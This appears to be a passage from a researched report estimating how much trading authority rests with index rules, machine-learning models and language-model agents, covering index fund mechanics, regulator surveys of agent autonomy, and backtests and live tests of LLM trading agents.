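Adding up the assets of firms known to use machine learning doesn't give a sensible maximum. The six firms in the Senate inquiry had about $680 billion in regulatory assets between them. Citadel accounted for $397 billion of that, although it had only $63 billion of investment capital and said it didn't use machine learning for fully automated trading.

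Machine learning models probably choose positions for at least several billion dollars of hedge fund money, and tens of billions is plausible, but public data aren't enough to set an upper limit. They don't show how much of investors' money each systematic firm has in positions that follow the models' forecasts without a person approving the trades.

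## Index funds as allocation by rule

An index fund buys the shares on a published list, in proportions set by a published formula. American index funds held $21.9 trillion in June 2026, about 1,800 times the best public estimate of what AI-driven hedge funds hold. Machine learning usually plays no part in choosing an index fund's holdings.

### From the list to the trades

Most share indices weight companies by market value, usually counting only the free float, which is the shares that outsiders can actually buy. Becker, Fahlenbrach and Mahdikhani (2026), in *The Global Rise of Index-Based Ownership of Firms*, write out what this means for a fund. If the fund has A dollars and the whole index is worth M, then in a company worth m it should hold

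H = A × m/M

dollars. Its fraction of that company is H/m, or A/M, which is the same for every company on the list. A $100 billion fund tracking a $50 trillion index owns 0.2% of each one. (Some real funds hold only a sample of the list, so the match is looser.)

Price changes alone therefore require no trading. If a company's shares double, its weight in the index rises, and the value of the fund's holding rises to match. The fund trades when investors put money in or take it out, when companies issue or buy back shares, and when companies join or leave the index. If investors add 1% to the fund, it buys 1% more of each stock it holds at current prices.

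List changes follow a timetable. On 4 September 2026, S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Bloom Energy, Illumina, and Everpure Set to Join S&P 500* (2026) announced three additions that would take effect before trading opened on Monday 21 September. *Strategic Index Reconstitution* (2026) explains that trackers usually trade on such changes in the closing auction of the previous trading day, in this case Friday 18 September. The auction collects buy and sell orders and fills them at a single price, which the index also uses, so a fund that buys there matches the index exactly.

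A fund could spread its buying over the two weeks and might pay less, but its return could then differ from the index's, a gap managers call tracking error. *On the hidden costs of passive investing* (2025) models this choice and finds that the more a manager wants to avoid tracking error, the closer the best plan comes to a single burst of buying near the close. If the manager's aversion is strong enough, that plan costs more than spreading the purchase over the final day.

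Index funds are probably one reason trading has moved towards the end of the day. About a third of trades in S&P 500 shares now happen in the last ten minutes, up from 27% in 2021, according to the Kent Clark Center, which polls economists. State Street's *Closing time* attributes much of the wider shift to indexing.

### One addition, worked through

Suppose an index is worth $60 trillion and the funds that track it hold $6 trillion, so they own 10% of every company in it. A company with 300 million freely traded shares, priced at $100 each, is about to join.

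| Closing price | Company's value | Weight in the index | Shares trackers must buy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $24 billion | 0.04% | 30 million | $2.4 billion |
| $100 | $30 billion | 0.05% | 30 million | $3.0 billion |
| $150 | $45 billion | 0.075% | 30 million | $4.5 billion |

The trackers need 30 million shares at any of these prices, because a higher price raises the company's weight and the formula allots just enough extra money to buy the same number of shares. If 5 million shares trade on an ordinary day, the trackers need six days' trading volume. At $100 a share, the purchase requires $3 billion. They could raise $1.2 billion by selling their 10% of a $12 billion company that is leaving the index, and the other $1.8 billion by trimming every remaining holding by 0.03%.

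Real additions can be similar in scale. When Reddit was about to join the S&P 500 in August 2026, index funds needed to buy nearly three times the stock's average daily trading volume, according to *Reddit is Up 11% Premarket After S&P 500 Addition* (Liverance, 2026).

Index funds' net demand for a company's shares is smaller when the company moves up from another index. Illumina and Everpure came from the S&P MidCap 400, so funds tracking that index had shares to sell when S&P 500 funds needed to buy. The three companies that left the S&P 500 in September moved to the SmallCap 600, whose trackers had to buy them.

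### How much trackers own

Index funds hold a far larger share of fund assets than of the stock market. In June 2026 they held 53.7% of the money in American long-term mutual funds and exchange-traded funds (ETFs), and 63.8% of the money in those that mainly buy US shares, according to the Investment Company Institute's *Active and Index Investing, June 2026* (2026). The institute's *2026 Investment Company Fact Book* (2026) puts index funds for US shares at 19% of the US stock market at the end of 2025 and active ones at 11%. Pension funds, hedge funds, insurers, individuals and others held the rest.

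Those figures exclude investors who track an index without being index funds. A pension fund, for example, may run an index portfolio itself. A "closet indexer" charges for active management but holds a portfolio close to the index.

Chinco and Sammon (2024), in *The passive ownership share is double what you think it is*, estimated how much of this money there is from trading on reconstitution days, when trackers adjust to a new list. Loualiche (2023), in conference slides with the same title as the paper he was discussing, reduces the method to one equation:

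money tracking the index × company's weight = shares traded × price

In the example above, the known funds need 30 million shares. If 60 million more shares than usual are traded at $100, the equation implies that $12 trillion tracks the index, twice the amount in the known funds. Chinco and Sammon applied this reasoning to additions and deletions across indices and estimated that passive investors owned 33.5% of the US market in 2021, compared with 16% for index funds alone. An earlier draft gave 37.8%, as Bloomberg reported.

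The method depends on how much of the extra volume comes from trackers. Klement, in *How much of the stock market is held*, suspects an overestimate, because many active managers also trade near the close, when it is easiest to find a buyer or seller. Loualiche adds that volume includes resales, such as shares that a hedge fund buys in the morning and sells to trackers in the auction. According to a speaker in State Street's *Disappearing Index Effect* (2023), trackers own 8% to 13% of the S&P 500, but about 30% of a company's market value trades in the closing auction on the day it joins the index. Hidden trackers and trading between intermediaries could both contribute to that difference.

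| Estimate | Date | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment Company Institute | End of 2025 | Index mutual funds and ETFs for US shares | 19% of the US market |
| Chinco and Sammon | 2021 | All money that appears to track an index | 33.5% of the US market |
| Becker and colleagues | End of 2023 | Investors whose holdings look like an index | 16.9% of the world market |

The 19% figure is the better measure of money allocated by rule because it leaves out closet indexers. They matter in a study of how prices behave, but their managers remain free to sell a company they dislike. The 19% also leaves out internally run index portfolios, which should count, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher. Becker and colleagues find that index ownership worldwide has grown from 3.0% in 2004.

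### Large owners that seldom trade

Index funds account for a much smaller share of trading than of ownership. If they owned 19% of the market and traded 5% of their holdings in a year, and total trading that year equaled the market's value, they would be on one side of about 1% of the volume. *Powering Past Peak Passive* (2024), a review of the research, also describes their share of trading as small, though it peaks sharply in the auctions held when index lists change.

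Investors can trade an ETF's shares among themselves without the fund buying or selling anything. The World Economic Forum estimated in 2018 that about 40% of trades reflected decisions to invest in a whole market or industry. That figure is more plausible if it includes trades in ETF shares.

### Whether prices respond less

Economists call demand inelastic when buyers want nearly the same amount whatever the price. An index fund's demand for a share is almost perfectly inelastic, as in the example of the 30 million shares. Sammon and Shim stress that someone else must sell whatever the funds buy, and the less other investors respond to price, the further it has to rise before they sell.

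Suppose that a 1% rise in price makes every investor except index trackers want 1% fewer shares. If trackers own 3% of the market, total demand falls by 0.97%. If they own 19%, it falls by only 0.81%, a response about 16% weaker. This calculation assumes that the other investors don't change their behaviour. In the older theory of Grossman and Stiglitz, research becomes more profitable as prices become less accurate, so some investors go back to doing it.

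Early results from researchers at the universities of California and Minnesota suggested that this correction is incomplete. *Passive Ownership Of S&P 500 Doubles In 7 Years* reports their finding that the market's elasticity fell 35% between 2004 and 2016, and that the growth of passive investing alone accounted for a 15% decline. Other changes must explain more than half of the fall.

Sammon (2025) looked directly for a loss of information in share prices by measuring how much they anticipate a company's earnings before the company announces them. He estimates that 30 years of growth in passive ownership reduced this measure by about a quarter of its average. The drop is small compared with the usual variation in the data, at a sixth of a standard deviation.

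Index providers dispute that this matters much. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Don't Shoot the Messenger* (2017) argued that trading, not ownership, sets prices, so 20% passive ownership implied little about market efficiency. The company earns money from index funds, but its argument is fair about day-to-day prices. It is weaker against the concern about elasticity, which is that index funds don't sell when a stock becomes too expensive.

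The shrinking price jump when stocks join an index is better evidence for their side. Shares gained an average of 2.8% on joining the S&P 500 between 1976 and 1983, and the State Street speaker said such gains had declined even as index tracking grew. If inelastic buying were becoming more powerful, the jump should have grown. But traders may have learned to buy likely additions early and have shares ready for the funds, which would shrink the jump without making the funds any more sensitive to price. Large jumps also still happen, as Reddit's 11% rise before the market opened shows.

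Swedroe argues in *Active Managers Keep Losing as Passive Investing Grows* that if index funds made prices less accurate, stock pickers should be finding more bargains, yet 98% of one broad group of institutional funds trailed their index over ten years. This is weak evidence that prices are accurate, because active investors as a group hold roughly what the market holds, so their average return after fees has to trail it however wrong prices are. In *Index funds make active managers worse*, Klement reports work by Hannah Unterberg suggesting that indexing itself contributes to the losses. When savers move from an active fund to an index fund, the active fund sells the shares it favoured, and the index fund buys back fewer of those and more of the ones the manager had avoided. The evidence so far favours a moderate loss of responsiveness, though its size is still in dispute.

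### Who decides

Choosing the list gives the index provider a good deal of power. To join the S&P 500, a company must have been listed for at least a year, and it needs positive earnings, a large enough market value, sufficient trading and most of its shares in public hands, according to Barchart's *S&P 500, MidCap 400, and SmallCap 600 Welcome New Members* (2026). More companies can meet those conditions than there are places, and a committee of S&P staff chooses among them. No single rule governs removal either. Robertson (2018) notes in *Passive in Name Only* that index providers direct trillions of dollars of investment and have begun to play a more active part in corporate governance.

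Fund sponsors, the companies that run the funds, have a different power, the vote attached to each share. Voting matters more for an index fund because a sponsor that distrusts a company's managers can't sell the fund's shares while the company stays in the index. Funds normally leave voting to their advisers. In the year to June 2025, American funds of all kinds voted for management's proposals 92% of the time and shareholders' proposals 25% of the time, according to the Investment Company Institute. The five largest fund groups managed 58% of mutual fund and ETF assets at the end of 2025, up from 35% in 2005, so relatively few organisations direct a large share of those votes.

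An index fund's software has almost no trading authority, even if it calculates every order and no person approves each one. The index provider's list, market prices and savers' deposits determine what the fund buys and how much, and the need to match the index largely determines when. Index funds therefore clearly show that automated trading does not imply AI control. They also count against the view that software merely carries out investors' decisions, because their investors have handed the choice of companies to a rule and the people who maintain it.

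An index provider could let a learned model choose an index's securities without any change in how the funds trade. Every fund tracking the index would buy the model's selections on the effective date, at any price, so the model would have authority over all the money following the index.

Models already choose the holdings of a few small ETFs. One of the best known, the AI Powered Equity ETF, launched in the United States in 2017 and held roughly $100 million in the mid-2020s, less than a thousandth of 1% of the money in American ETFs. No fund of this kind has grown very large. Morningstar's *Top Asset Management Trends in 2026* (2026) reports that index strategies hold 87.5% of ETF assets and that none of the 20 largest US ETFs is actively managed.

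## What regulators' surveys say about the authority given to AI

Regulators can ask firms who or what made a decision, which trading volumes and fund documents rarely show. In the most detailed survey, conducted in the UK, 80% of the firms that answered detailed questions in 2026 had deployed AI agents. An AI agent is a system, now usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal over several steps and can use tools such as a brokerage account. 2% of the firms had given an agent broad autonomy, and at most 9% used or planned to use agents to execute trades.

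This is fairly good evidence that the participating banks, insurers and investment firms rarely let such agents trade. It is much weaker evidence about the learned models that hedge funds and market makers have used for years, because the questions about autonomy concerned agents, and probably few respondents were specialist traders.

### Four levels of autonomy

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the FCA, came out on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 86% of them used AI in some form. Only 105 completed the full survey, which had the detailed questions about agents. Those questions distinguished four levels of autonomy.

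| Level | What the agent does | Firms with such an agent | What it might do with shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Recommends an action, which a person decides on and carries out | 80% | Suggests a sale to a fund manager |
| Action within rules | Carries out actions under rules set in advance | 46% | Sells a tenth of any holding that falls 5% |
| Conditional autonomy | Acts alone, but needs a person's approval for certain actions | 22% | Trades freely up to $1 million and asks above that |
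| Broad autonomy | Starts and carries out actions with limited human involvement at the time | 2% | Picks and places trades all day under an overall loss limit |

The examples in the last column are illustrations, because the survey covered agents of every kind. The percentages add up to 150% because one firm can run several agents with different degrees of autonomy. If all 105 firms answered, 2% is two firms and 22% is 23 firms.

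An agent can hold trading authority with much less than broad autonomy. Under conditional autonomy, its authority depends on which actions need approval. An agent with the $1 million ceiling in the table could make 500 trades of $900,000 each, totaling $450 million, without approval. Rules set in advance can also leave an agent a lot of choice, for example if they let it buy shares in any large American company as long as it spends no more than $5 million a day. The 2% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of firms that let agents act without approval, which could be close to half.

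Firms used these agents mostly for work unrelated to markets, most commonly productivity and coding. About 16% of firms used agents to communicate with customers automatically, and 34% either did so or planned to within the next year. No more than 9%, which would be nine firms, used or planned to use them for sensitive activities such as executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes firms as still reluctant to hand over such decisions.

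Even the 9% figure doesn't measure how much authority AI has over trading. It would include an agent that only carries out trustees' orders, but not one that picks investments for a manager who always accepts them, because that would count as decision support. The figures also don't show whether the two firms with broadly autonomous agents let them trade.

### The other 2%, from 2024

The previous survey also produced a figure of 2%, but it can't be compared directly with the 2026 figure because it is a share of AI uses rather than of firms. For the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 118 firms listed their use cases, meaning the separate tasks for which they used AI. Of these use cases, 55% involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous.

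Suppose 100 firms have ten uses of AI each, and 20 of the 1,000 uses, or 2%, are fully autonomous. The share of firms with a fully autonomous system could be as low as 2%, if two firms have ten each, or as high as 20%, if 20 firms have one each. Autonomy could therefore have spread a lot between the surveys, or hardly at all.

The two surveys also counted different kinds of system. In 2024 the Bank and the FCA asked about all AI, including older types of machine-learning model. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees to make a prediction, was the most common type, with 32% of use cases. Transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots, made up 10%. A model that blocks suspicious card payments by itself could count as fully autonomous in the 2024 survey, but it would affect the 2026 figure only if its owner thought of it as an agent.

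The 2024 results don't make clear what share of use cases were semi-autonomous, meaning that they made a range of decisions alone but left critical or ambiguous ones to people. After giving the 55% figure, the Bank of England puts the share at 24% "of those". Taken literally, that is about 13% of all use cases, but the Bank may have meant 24% of all of them. In the caption to its chart, the Bank also labels the figures as percentages of firms, not use cases.

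A further 2% of use cases in 2024 combined automation with "dynamic models", presumably models that adapt while in use. If so, models that both kept learning and made decisions were rare among these firms. However, banks and insurers supplied most of the answers, so the survey is weak evidence of how often trading firms use such models.

### Surveys in Hong Kong and worldwide

Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) surveyed 20 large financial groups and 78 of their licensed affiliates in July and August 2026. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業*, a Chinese-language news report, reports that 30% used agentic AI and another 25% were running pilots. They used it mainly for finding information, drafting, software development and operational work, but also for some trading-related activities, which could include anything from checking that a trade has settled to choosing what to buy. The published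 percentages are all multiples of five, which would fit one answer from each of the 20 groups; if so, the 30% would be six groups.

A study by Hong Kong's Academy of Finance found that 13% of financial institutions had adopted agentic AI and another 56% planned to. According to HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%*, the study ran from January to July, and the institutions gave priority to internal processes such as customer checks and risk management. The SFC's figure is more than twice as high. This may be partly because the SFC chose large groups, which often adopt new technology earlier, or because it asked them slightly later.

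The worldwide figures are higher still. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 52% of finance firms used agentic AI, according to CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, reported in June 2026 that 62% of financial services firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That means about 58% of all firms in the group's survey had autonomous agents, compared with the 2% with broad autonomy in the UK. The gap is so wide that the two surveys almost certainly used different definitions of autonomy. An agent that updates a customer's record without asking might be counted as autonomous in one survey but as acting within rules in the other.

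The share of firms using AI agents ranges from 13% to 80% across the surveys, depending on who conducted them, which firms they covered and how they defined an agent. None of these percentages measures the share of trading done by agents, and a firm whose only agent writes code counts as much as one whose agent runs a portfolio.

International bodies have written more about how firms should control AI than about how many trades it decides. In a 2025 report, IOSCO, the organisation of the world's securities regulators, named algorithmic trading as one of the areas where firms increasingly use AI to support decisions. "Support" can mean a forecast that an analyst ignores or one that a program acts on at once. CNA reports that in June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among large economies, called for tighter safeguards because AI agents posed a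 distinct challenge to human oversight. The FSB's 12 practices for responsible adoption cover matters such as testing, management oversight and incident handling.

Regulators seem unlikely to require a person to approve every trade. According to HK01, the SFC wants controls that match an application's authority and potential impact, and does not require human approval of each action. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England has called it unrealistic to rely on a person to check everything an agent does. Because the rules may let firms decide when approval is needed, surveys will need to record how often firms do without it.

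### The Financial Policy Committee's view in November 2026

According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee believes firms have so far made limited use of agentic AI in systemically important financial functions, which are those whose failure could damage the whole financial system. The committee wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority and independence.

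The committee had reached much the same view on 1 April, according to CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes agents that are more sophisticated than in July. It also describes recent incidents that showed how hard agents are to control, both individually and in groups.

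The committee's judgement supports the execution view of today's agents but, like its view in April, doesn't cover learned models that aren't agents. A hedge fund could also give an agent full control of a few hundred million pounds without performing a systemically important function. The committee is part of the Bank, which helped run the survey, so its judgement and the survey are not entirely independent evidence.

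Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the committee, compared AI agents with older kinds of delegation in a speech in November. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises his argument that AI may bring a "new age of delegation", but that the risk of an agent pursuing aims other than its principal's is old. Investors already face it when they hand money to a fund manager. Hall stressed governance, transparency and accountability, but didn't ask for new regulations. All three are easier to achieve if a firm knows exactly which decisions it has delegated.

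### Counting firms when the money is elsewhere

A count of firms gives a small insurer the same weight as a global bank. If the two firms with broadly autonomous agents each managed $100 billion and the other 103 managed $1 billion each, those two would hold two thirds of the money despite being only 2% of the firms. But they could equally be two small start-ups. In either case, the agents might control all of a firm's portfolio or a tiny experimental part of it.

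Counting AI systems instead of firms gives large firms more weight, but not in proportion to their money. Lewis Silkin reports that the ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 43% of the AI systems in the 2026 survey and 62% of those that firms rated as highly material, meaning that they matter a lot to the firm's business. A bank may list a staff chatbot and a model that trades billions of dollars as one system each.

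The respondents may also differ from the rest of the industry. As Legal 500 points out, the results describe the firms that took part. Both the respondents and the questions had also changed since 2024. If none of the 91 firms that skipped the full survey used agents, 43% of all 196 firms would be using them, compared with 80% of the 105 that took the full survey. The result based on two firms is also very imprecise. Even if the 105 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%.

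Hedge funds and proprietary traders matter most for this question, but they are hard to find in the results. In 2024, 87 of the 118 respondents to the UK survey were UK banks, insurers or international banks. The other 31 covered every other kind of firm, including non-bank lenders, exchanges, payment companies, fund managers and brokers. The Bank of England grouped "alternatives", a term that normally includes hedge funds, with asset managers, wealth managers and brokers. Its list of firm types didn't mention proprietary traders. The survey would also miss an American fund with no regulated business in Britain, and individuals who connect an agent to their own brokerage accounts.

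### Models that firms may not call AI

The four trading firms in the AFM's study used machine learning in most of their algorithms. A firm like these could truthfully tell a British regulator that it has no AI agents executing trades. Its machine-learning forecasts might still trigger thousands of trades an hour through human-written code that nobody calls an agent.

As firms adopt more generative AI, older models make up a smaller share of the AI systems they report. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI, made up 17% of use cases in 2024. In 2026, generative AI accounted for 56% of the AI systems that firms reported. If a fund manager with ten learned trading models among its 40 AI systems adds 60 writing and coding assistants, trading models fall from 25% of its systems to 10%, even though it still uses all ten as before.

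Firms' own statements about authority can also conflict with other reports. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article based on the Financial Times, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades on its own. An earlier press report said AI both chose and executed the trades in Bridgewater's machine-learning fund. Both accounts could be true if a person approves the final list of trades, or if the newer statement concerns only agents built on language models. A yes-or-no question about whether "AI decides" would not show which explanation is correct.

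Human oversight is equally hard to judge from a survey answer. In the 2026 survey, 94% of the firms that completed the full version had firm-wide policies or principles on AI, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. According to Lewis Silkin, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, compared with 24% for systems from other companies. A manager who doesn't understand a model can still reject its trades, but has less basis for deciding which ones to reject.

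### Asking about trades instead of AI

A regulator could measure trading authority by asking each firm, "What value of trades did a learned model choose last year and send to the market without a person approving each one?" Firms should report the amount in money alongside their total trading, with separate figures for frozen models, adaptive models and AI agents. The question should define choosing as selecting both the asset and the size of the trade, which would exclude ordinary execution algorithms.

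A hypothetical firm trades $10 billion of shares in a year. Its managers choose $6 billion of these trades and pass the orders to execution algorithms. A learned model proposes another $3 billion, and the managers approve each trade. The model chooses and sends the last $1 billion without approval. The firm's answer would be $1 billion, or 10% of its trading, although nearly all of the $10 billion was algorithmic. A survey that counts firms would record it only as a firm that uses AI.

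The regulator would also need to know how often people reject the model's proposals. If the managers in this example rejected one in three, they were clearly making decisions, but if they rejected one in 5,000, the model in effect chose $4 billion of the trades. Because a market maker can trade huge amounts while holding very little, the regulator should ask for both each model's trading volume and the largest position it is allowed to take.

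Financial regulators already collect some relevant data in monetary terms. The Bank tracks how much hedge funds borrow against government bonds. For many investment decisions, the FCA's transaction reports identify the person or algorithm responsible within the firm. Adding up the value of the trades attributed to algorithms would give a first estimate of how much trading algorithms decide. An extra label in the reports could distinguish machine learning models from fixed rules. The FCA would still need to ask firms about human approval, because a manager who accepts every suggestion from a model may be recorded as the person who made the decision.

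## Language-model agents as traders

Robinhood, an American brokerage app, lets customers open accounts in which an AI agent can buy and sell. About 200,000 customers had opened one by late October 2026, but their agents appear to do only about 0.1% of the share trading at Robinhood. In the most careful test so far, agents of this kind picked shares no better than chance. Large banks and hedge funds reportedly still don't let AI decide their trades.

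### From a prompt to an order

A language model takes in text and produces text, so a trading agent combines the model with ordinary software. The software collects prices, news and the state of the account and writes them into a prompt. The model reasons about this information and may call a tool, for example to look up a company's latest results, before replying with an order in a fixed format. The software checks the order, sends it to a broker or a simulator, and includes the result in the next prompt.

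*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) describes a simple agent of this kind. After every fifth trading day, the agent receives data on the whole market, a list of its holdings, and prices and headlines for 56 large American companies. It can reply with orders, such as to buy one stock until it makes up a tenth of the account or to sell half its holding of another. An empty reply leaves the portfolio unchanged.

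The model in such an agent usually doesn't learn from its trades. Its weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed, and its only memory is the text that the software saves and adds to later prompts. The agent can still respond differently to the same prices on two days, because the saved text has changed or because the model picks its words partly at random.

Much of the early research concerned how to organise the model's notes and reasoning. FinMem, from 2023, gives the model a layered memory of past events. *TradingAgents* (2024) splits the work among seven roles in a simulated trading firm: four kinds of analyst, a researcher, a trader and a risk manager. The paper also describes systems such as QuantAgent, in which the language model writes forecasting formulas for other software. A model in that position could influence thousands of trades without the authority to place one.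 More recently, Trading-R1 used reinforcement learning to train the model itself. Many of these systems beat the market in backtests, which replay past prices, usually over a few months.

### When the model has already read about the test period

A backtest is meant to show what an agent would have done without knowing the future. But if a language model was trained on text up to early 2026, its training data covers the markets of 2022, including which companies did badly and why. In a backtest on 2022, its apparent forecasts may be recalled from that data.

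Wang measured this directly by asking GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any market data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. Its ranking of the moves had a correlation of 0.69 with the actual ranking. For periods after its training ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

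Researchers can replace company names with codes and remove the dates to make recognition less likely, but a model might still recognise a fall of a third in a month followed by a fast recovery. They can also limit the test to the months since training ended, as the StockBench benchmark does, but this leaves little data. The FinSABER benchmark covers two decades of events that were in the models' training text. Newer models usually have fewer months available for a fair test, because they are trained on more recent text.

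The timing of news can produce a false profit in a backtest even without a language model. If a company announces good results at 4:05 p.m., five minutes after the market closes, a backtest that matches news to prices by date will let the agent buy at the 4:00 price. Wang tested a simple rule of buying a share after good earnings news and betting against it after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when news was matched to prices by date. It lost 0.07% per trade when it was applied to each headline only after publication, with trades made at the next morning's opening price.

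The choice of shares can also reveal information about the future. The 56 companies are all large in 2026, which nobody could have known at the start of 2020. An equal investment in each would have returned 40.1% in 2020, against 17.2% for a fund tracking the S&P 500.

### Live contests and luck

Live tests avoid the memory problem because the models can't have seen future prices in their training data. In the best-known test, Alpha Arena, the start-up Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for 17 days in October and November 2025. Qwen3 Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, gained about 22%, and a DeepSeek model gained about 5%. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each lost between about 30% and 63%.

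*LiveTradeBench* (2025) tested language-model agents for 50 days in the stock market and in prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events. Strong results in one market didn't carry over to the other, and a high place in LMArena, a general ranking of chatbots, didn't necessarily mean better trading. *LiveTradeBench* concludes that different markets need different skills, but the same pattern would appear if most of the results were luck.

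The Sharpe ratio gives a way to work out how much luck to expect. Suppose an agent's returns above cash over n days have an average of m and a standard deviation of s. Chance typically moves the average by s/√n, so it moves the daily Sharpe ratio, m/s, by about 1/√n. (The fuller formula is √((1 + S²/2)/n), where S is the daily ratio, but S is so small that the extra term hardly matters.) A year has about 252 trading days, and multiplying by √252 gives the error in the yearly ratio:

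standard error ≈ √(252/n)

The last column below shows the expected Sharpe ratio of the best of six agents that have no skill and trade independently. The Alpha Arena calculation uses 365 trading days a year because cryptocurrencies trade every day.

| Length of test | Standard error of the yearly Sharpe ratio | Best of six agents without skill |
|---|---|---|
| 17 days (Alpha Arena) | 4.6 | 5.9 |
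| 50 trading days | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 217 trading days | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 4 years | 0.5 | 0.6 |

After 50 trading days, an agent's Sharpe ratio would have to be about 4.5 to be two standard errors above zero. The best neural-network portfolio in the academic study of American shares described earlier reached 1.35 before trading costs. At that ratio, a live test would take over two years to reach the same threshold.

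The same is true of plain returns. If an agent's account moves by 1% on a typical day, luck alone will leave it about 7% up or down after 50 days. If the agent has a true Sharpe ratio of 1, which would be very good, skill adds only about 3% over the 50 days, and it would still lose money in about a third of such tests. Alpha Arena's ranking therefore can't show that Qwen3 Max was the better trader, and it isn't evidence about the models that have since replaced all six.

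### Many runs of the same test

The main advantage of a backtest, despite its faults, is that researchers can repeat it as often as they like. Wang ran six models 91 times through three periods in the American market: the rise of January to November 2026, the long fall of 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. The models ranged from Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B to mid-size commercial ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent started with $100,000 and could hold at most ten shares. Every trade cost 0.05% plus a tenth of the overnight price change and an estimate of market impact.

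In runs with names and dates hidden, no model had an average return above 8.1% in 2026, when the S&P 500 fund returned 12.1%. All six did better than the fund in 2022, but mostly because they kept much of their money in cash. In 2020 they sold during the crash and bought back in too late. On average they had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak in February, 14% at the bottom in March and 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

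Wang then removed the part of each return that came from holding the market or from favouring small companies, growth companies or recent winners. The remainder is the agent's alpha. None of the 91 runs had an alpha that differed significantly from zero. This is weak evidence that the agents had no advantage, because a year of data gives each alpha a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and a real advantage of 10% a year could go unnoticed in a single run. The average alpha over all the runs is stronger evidence. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so a general advantage of more than about 0.1% a year is unlikely.

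The agents' individual choices were no better. For each share an agent traded, Wang substituted a random one from the same industry on the same day, and repeated this 1,000 times. The agents' real decisions ranked at the 54th percentile, and with no skill they would have ranked at the 50th on average. The shares they sold beat the market by 0.32% over the next five days.

The agents' failure in 2020 and 2022 is more significant because memory of those years could have helped them, and some runs even showed them the real names and dates. But the test didn't include any company's largest model. It also can't be used to rank the models it did include, because two runs of the same model with different random seeds ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. In 2026, the older Claude Haiku 4.5 made 7.2% and the newer Haiku 5.5 made 2.4%, with one hidden-name run each, but that 4.8-point gap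 is smaller than the average difference between two runs of one model.

### What the users and the software decide

Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, report on two groups of agents that their company, DX Research Group, ran for its users. In the first, 3,505 accounts traded 12 joke cryptocurrencies with real money for 21 days. The median account ended with about half its starting value, and 16.2% made a profit. Together, users withdrew 92% of the currency they had deposited, so the larger accounts probably did much better than the small ones. The fee was a deliberately harsh 2.3% per trade, so an account that bought and sold its entire holdings 15 times would have lost half its value to fees alone.

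The second group traded perpetual futures, which are futures that never expire, on the Hyperliquid exchange. Most of these agents had $10,000 of pretend money and traded at live prices. Between 8 June and 26 July 2026, the agents lost $217,000 in total, or $148,000 before fees. Over one week in August, 15% of them were in profit, compared with 53% of a sample of human traders on the same exchange. The human sample came from a leaderboard, which may have left out some of the worst traders. However, the simulation overstated the agents' results by ignoring market impact and the regular payments that holders of these futures make to one another.

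| Test | Models | Money per agent | Period | Trading costs | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena | Six leading models of 2025 | $10,000, real | 17 days | Exchange fees | One another | Two gained, four lost about 30% or more |
| Wang | Six small and mid-size models | $100,000, simulated | 2020, 2022 and most of 2026 | 0.05% plus market impact and part of the overnight move | Market and style returns, random choices | No significant alpha in 91 runs |
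| Barton and colleagues, joke currencies | Qwen3-235B | Users' own deposits, real | 21 days | 2.3% | Starting value | 16.2% made a profit |
| Barton and colleagues, futures | Mostly qwen3.7-plus | Mostly $10,000, simulated | June to August 2026 | 0.055% at the restated rate | Human traders | 15% ahead over a week, against 53% |

The futures agents had less authority than they seemed to. Leverage, the size of a position relative to the money behind it, depended heavily on a risk slider that the user set from 1 to 5, and each step added about 0.4. The agents didn't reduce leverage in riskier markets. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 positions into six groups by how much prices had been swinging. The median leverage was five in every group, and the positions in the most volatile markets lost the most.

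The software also influenced what the agents bought. Their prompt listed nine currencies and other assets: the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most heavily traded. Those nine accounted for 46.5% of new positions, compared with 8.9% if the agents had chosen at random. Agents picked the third-biggest gainer, which was on the list, 1.75 times as often as the fourth-biggest, which was otherwise similar but not listed. Whoever designs such a list has some power over what thousands of agents buy, even if no agent has instructions to follow it.

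Two other results also indicate that an agent's design and prompt matter more than its language model. *When Agents Trade* (2025) tested four agent designs in live share and cryptocurrency markets and found that the choice of design affected results more than the choice of language model. In Wang's backtests, adding one prompt rule to hold 30% cash in uncertain or dangerous markets cut GPT-5.6 Luna's share holdings by 30 percentage points.

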